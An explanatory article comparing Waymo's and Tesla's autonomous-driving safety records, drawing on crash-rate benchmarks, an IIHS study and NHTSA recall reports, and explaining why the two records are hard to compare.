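Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate over the same mileage. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, Waymo's true rate is very probably at least 80% below the human rate.

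The reduction in injury crashes is largest at junctions, where Waymo had 15 with other vehicles, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 compared with 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car has little control over being hit from behind, which may explain much of the difference.

Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag opened also seems to have fallen over time. The company counted 34 in its first 71.1 million miles and about 46 in the next 200 million, roughly half as many per mile, while the human benchmark hardly changed. Waymo improved its software and entered new cities over the same period, so the fall can't be credited to any single change.

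Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. But the result depends on several choices in the method.

Waymo raises the human injury rate because police never hear of about a third of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, since nobody can be hurt inside them, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger, according to data from California's regulator.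 The count of airbag deployments also shows an 82% reduction, and it avoids both problems because Waymo doesn't adjust it and an airbag can open without hurting anyone.

The benchmarks are averages for all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The figures therefore show that Waymo's cars crash less than the traffic around them, which is a lower standard than matching a careful driver. The benchmarks also leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars have had some of their most serious problems this year.

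An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found a smaller advantage for crashes in general and nearly the same one for injuries. The researchers examined crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then kept the 22% of the remaining 736 crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places.

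Waymo's cars had crashes with injuries 81% less often than human drivers. The overall reduction was 68%, ranging from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4% higher than for humans. The study relied on its researchers' judgement of what people would report, and on Waymo for the number of miles. No other company publishes its driverless miles, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for any of Waymo's competitors.

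### Where Waymo's software went wrong

Even a good crash rate is weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations, because a fault that injured someone once in 100 million miles would have added only about three crashes to Waymo's 180 or so. The company's recalls are more informative. Waymo owns all its cars, so a recall usually means a software update, but the company still has to tell NHTSA what went wrong. Most of these accounts, though brief and written by Waymo itself, show at which step the software failed.

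| Situation | Events Waymo reported | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed backwards | 2 collisions, December 2023 | Wrong forecast of its movement | Software |
| Gates and chains | 16 collisions, 2022–2024 | Poor detection or a wrong response | Software |
| Stopped school buses | 12 citations, autumn 2025 | Car stopped, then moved off too early | Software |
| Flooded road | 1 car, April 2026 | Car detected the water but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive |
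| Freeway roadworks | 13 entries, April–May 2026 | Closure not recognised, or other hazards put first | Software and advance information |

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards with the pickup's front wheels turned, so it stayed at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how a Waymo approaching from behind wrongly predicted where the pickup would go and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. The software must have detected the pickup to predict its movement at all, as Uber's had detected the pedestrian in Tempe, so the failure was in understanding how the pickup would move. Two cars running the same software also made the same mistake within minutes, which two human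 drivers would have been less likely to do.

The collisions with gates and chains are the only case in the table where the sensors may have been at fault. Waymo attributes them to how its software either detected or responded to the barriers, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) does not separate the two. Chains are hard for lidar to detect. If neighbouring pulses land 7 centimetres apart, as in the earlier example at 40 metres, a horizontal chain 2 centimetres thick will usually fall between two rows of them. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA began asking about it in May 2024. It finished installing an update in December 2024 and says the update significantly reduced the chance of such collisions.

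Another recall concerned poles standing in areas where cars can drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the driving software and the map as the recalled components. An advance survey should handle fixed objects such as poles best, so this case counts against relying on the survey alone.

### School buses and the power cut

In the US, drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but sometimes set off again too soon. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking the bus, so the car moved off to clear the way.

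Both rules had existed for some time without causing this trouble, which began when a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The cars hit nobody, but they received 12 citations in under two months. This is an example of the seesaw problem, because an improvement to one part of the software made a decision worse that had been working. Since an update can have this effect, a company can't treat the miles driven by successive versions as one record.

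Waymo installed a correction between November 5 and 17. It filed its report just three weeks later and counted only the citations it had linked to this fault, so the report is weak evidence that its cars have stopped passing buses illegally.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Many Waymos stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many signals out, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The software had detected the dark signals and had the right rule for them, but it relied too often on remote confirmation before acting on that rule. Waymo said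 it would give the cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

### Floods and closed freeways

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio (Miami Herald, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The planner responded wrongly to a hazard that perception had detected.

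Two months earlier, Waymo had shown a flooded cul-de-sac among the scenes its new simulator could generate. Generating an event is evidently not enough unless the car also learns the right response. Waymo's immediate remedy was to use weather limits and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Restricting service this way is the environmental control described earlier. It works without improving the car's judgement, but it depends on forecasting the flood. In May, Waymo was still developing a permanent fix.

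Freeways have been harder for Waymo. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks, five on the same day. On May 18, seven more entered closed lanes in the Bay Area by driving between the cones. Some had not recognised the construction zone, and some had prioritised avoiding another hazard, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo twice restricted freeway driving, and in June it released an update that improved recognition of roadworks, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. It also arranged to get better information about planned closures and to let remote staff do more to help. Freeway service began to resume on June 25.

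The update did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite the earlier corrections (quoted in Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways in every market, including those the order did not cover (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

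Later that month, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was issued because its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo did not yet have a final fix, so it was keeping the cars off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo said that none of the 11 incidents had led to a collision or an injury (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Its crash statistics therefore don't reflect the problem that led California to act.

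The other recall was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already installed an update for this. The cars could stop for an officer, which Google's cars could not do in 2014, but they did not always stay stopped long enough.

In most of these cases the car detected what it needed to and then misjudged it, so a better sensor would not have helped. Sensors still matter. Waymo's cars rarely miss large objects, perhaps because they carry cameras, lidar and radar, so most of their remaining errors are errors of judgement. An explicit list of objects doesn't guarantee a good decision, but in these cases it usually let engineers identify which step had failed.

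### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla's robotaxi service started with about a dozen cars, each with an observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025). Some cars have since run without an observer, and on its July 22 earnings call, Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026).

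By the rule of three, Tesla's 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 7.9 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Even if "notable" covers every injury, Tesla's record is therefore compatible with an injury crash rate more than twice that of human drivers.

Over 380,000 miles in Austin, average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 injury crashes, with a 29% chance of having none. Cars with Waymo's Austin rate of 0.52 per million miles would have an 82% chance of having none. The clean record is therefore somewhat better evidence for a good system than for an ordinary one, but it can't establish either. Tesla also drives in Dallas and Houston, where the human rate may differ.

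More miles would soon make the claim testable. If there were no injury crashes in the million unsupervised miles that Tesla announced in September, the upper limit on the injury crash rate would be 3 per million miles, just below the human benchmark. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 33 injury crashes, enough for a useful comparison. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December, but these may include supervised miles, so they can't yet be used for that comparison.

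On October 9, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that the review covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes. The evidence consists of one complaint and three videos from social media, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. School zones are still a good test of understanding, because the lower limit applies only at certain times and a car has to determine whether it is in effect.

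### Tesla's supervised system

The record of supervised FSD is much longer and much harder to interpret. On October 9, 2025, NHTSA announced an investigation into traffic violations covering 2.88 million cars, in addition to its inquiry into crashes in poor visibility. It was reviewing 58 reports of cars that ran red lights, changed into lanes against the traffic or broke other rules, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. These figures come from *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reposted by Sina.

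In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Four of the six caused injuries. Some owners also complained that the software had misread traffic lights or had not come to a complete stop for them. NHTSA also planned to examine how the system behaves at railway crossings. Tesla updated the software that week but had not commented on the investigation. Like the visibility inquiry, the investigation began as a preliminary evaluation.

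These reports don't show whether the software failed to detect the red lights, linked them to the wrong lane, or detected them correctly and drove on. Tesla may be able to find out, since Elluswamy says its network can output the lights it detects. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. More training images could help a network that misreads lights, while an HD map would record which lane each light controls. Neither would help if the network's path doesn't depend on the lights it detects.

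The 58 reports also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because owners choose whether to complain, and most errors presumably end with the driver braking and nobody filing a report.

Federal records of fatal crashes are no easier to use, because the public versions are redacted, which limits what outsiders can learn about the cause. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes in which either FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, was listed as engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

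Driving software can be engaged while the driver is overriding it. In one Texas crash, a Tesla ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Law360 calls the system Autopilot, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it Full Self-Driving. A count of fatal crashes with the system engaged would include this one, although the driver caused it according to the NTSB's finding.

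### Why the records can't be compared directly

A supervised car's crash record reflects both the software and the driver. Suppose that every 10,000 miles the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and an attentive driver corrects 99% of these mistakes. The car then crashes once every million miles. A driverless car with the same crash rate must make such mistakes 100 times less often. Supervision can also fail. IIHS warns that monitoring a car is monotonous, that attention fades, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

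Road type also affects safety comparisons. Tesla's customers use FSD wherever they like, including on motorways, where people have fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in a handful of cities with little snow. A supervised system could therefore look safer than Waymo's simply because its owners use it on the easier parts of their journeys.

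The companies also report under different rules. NHTSA requires operators of driverless cars to report even fairly minor crashes, but for driver assistance it asks only for the more serious ones. Until a change in 2025, a driverless car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park counted as having crashed. A driverless car's sensors are expensive, so a light impact is more likely to exceed the damage threshold for reporting. These differences make driverless fleets look worse in raw counts. Researchers can't correct for them because Tesla redacts parts of its reports and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

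Austin offers the best chance of a fair comparison between Waymo and Tesla, because both drive there without a human on board. Waymo had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026, with about 11 injury crashes. If Tesla's rate were four times as high, three million driverless miles in Austin would probably be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a twofold difference would probably take tens of millions of miles, partly because 11 crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's own rate precisely.

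Even a clear result would not isolate the value of explicit perception, because Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in their sensors, maps, training data, remote staff and the separate software that checks each planned path. Each company also chooses which streets in the city it serves, and can avoid the ones its software handles badly.
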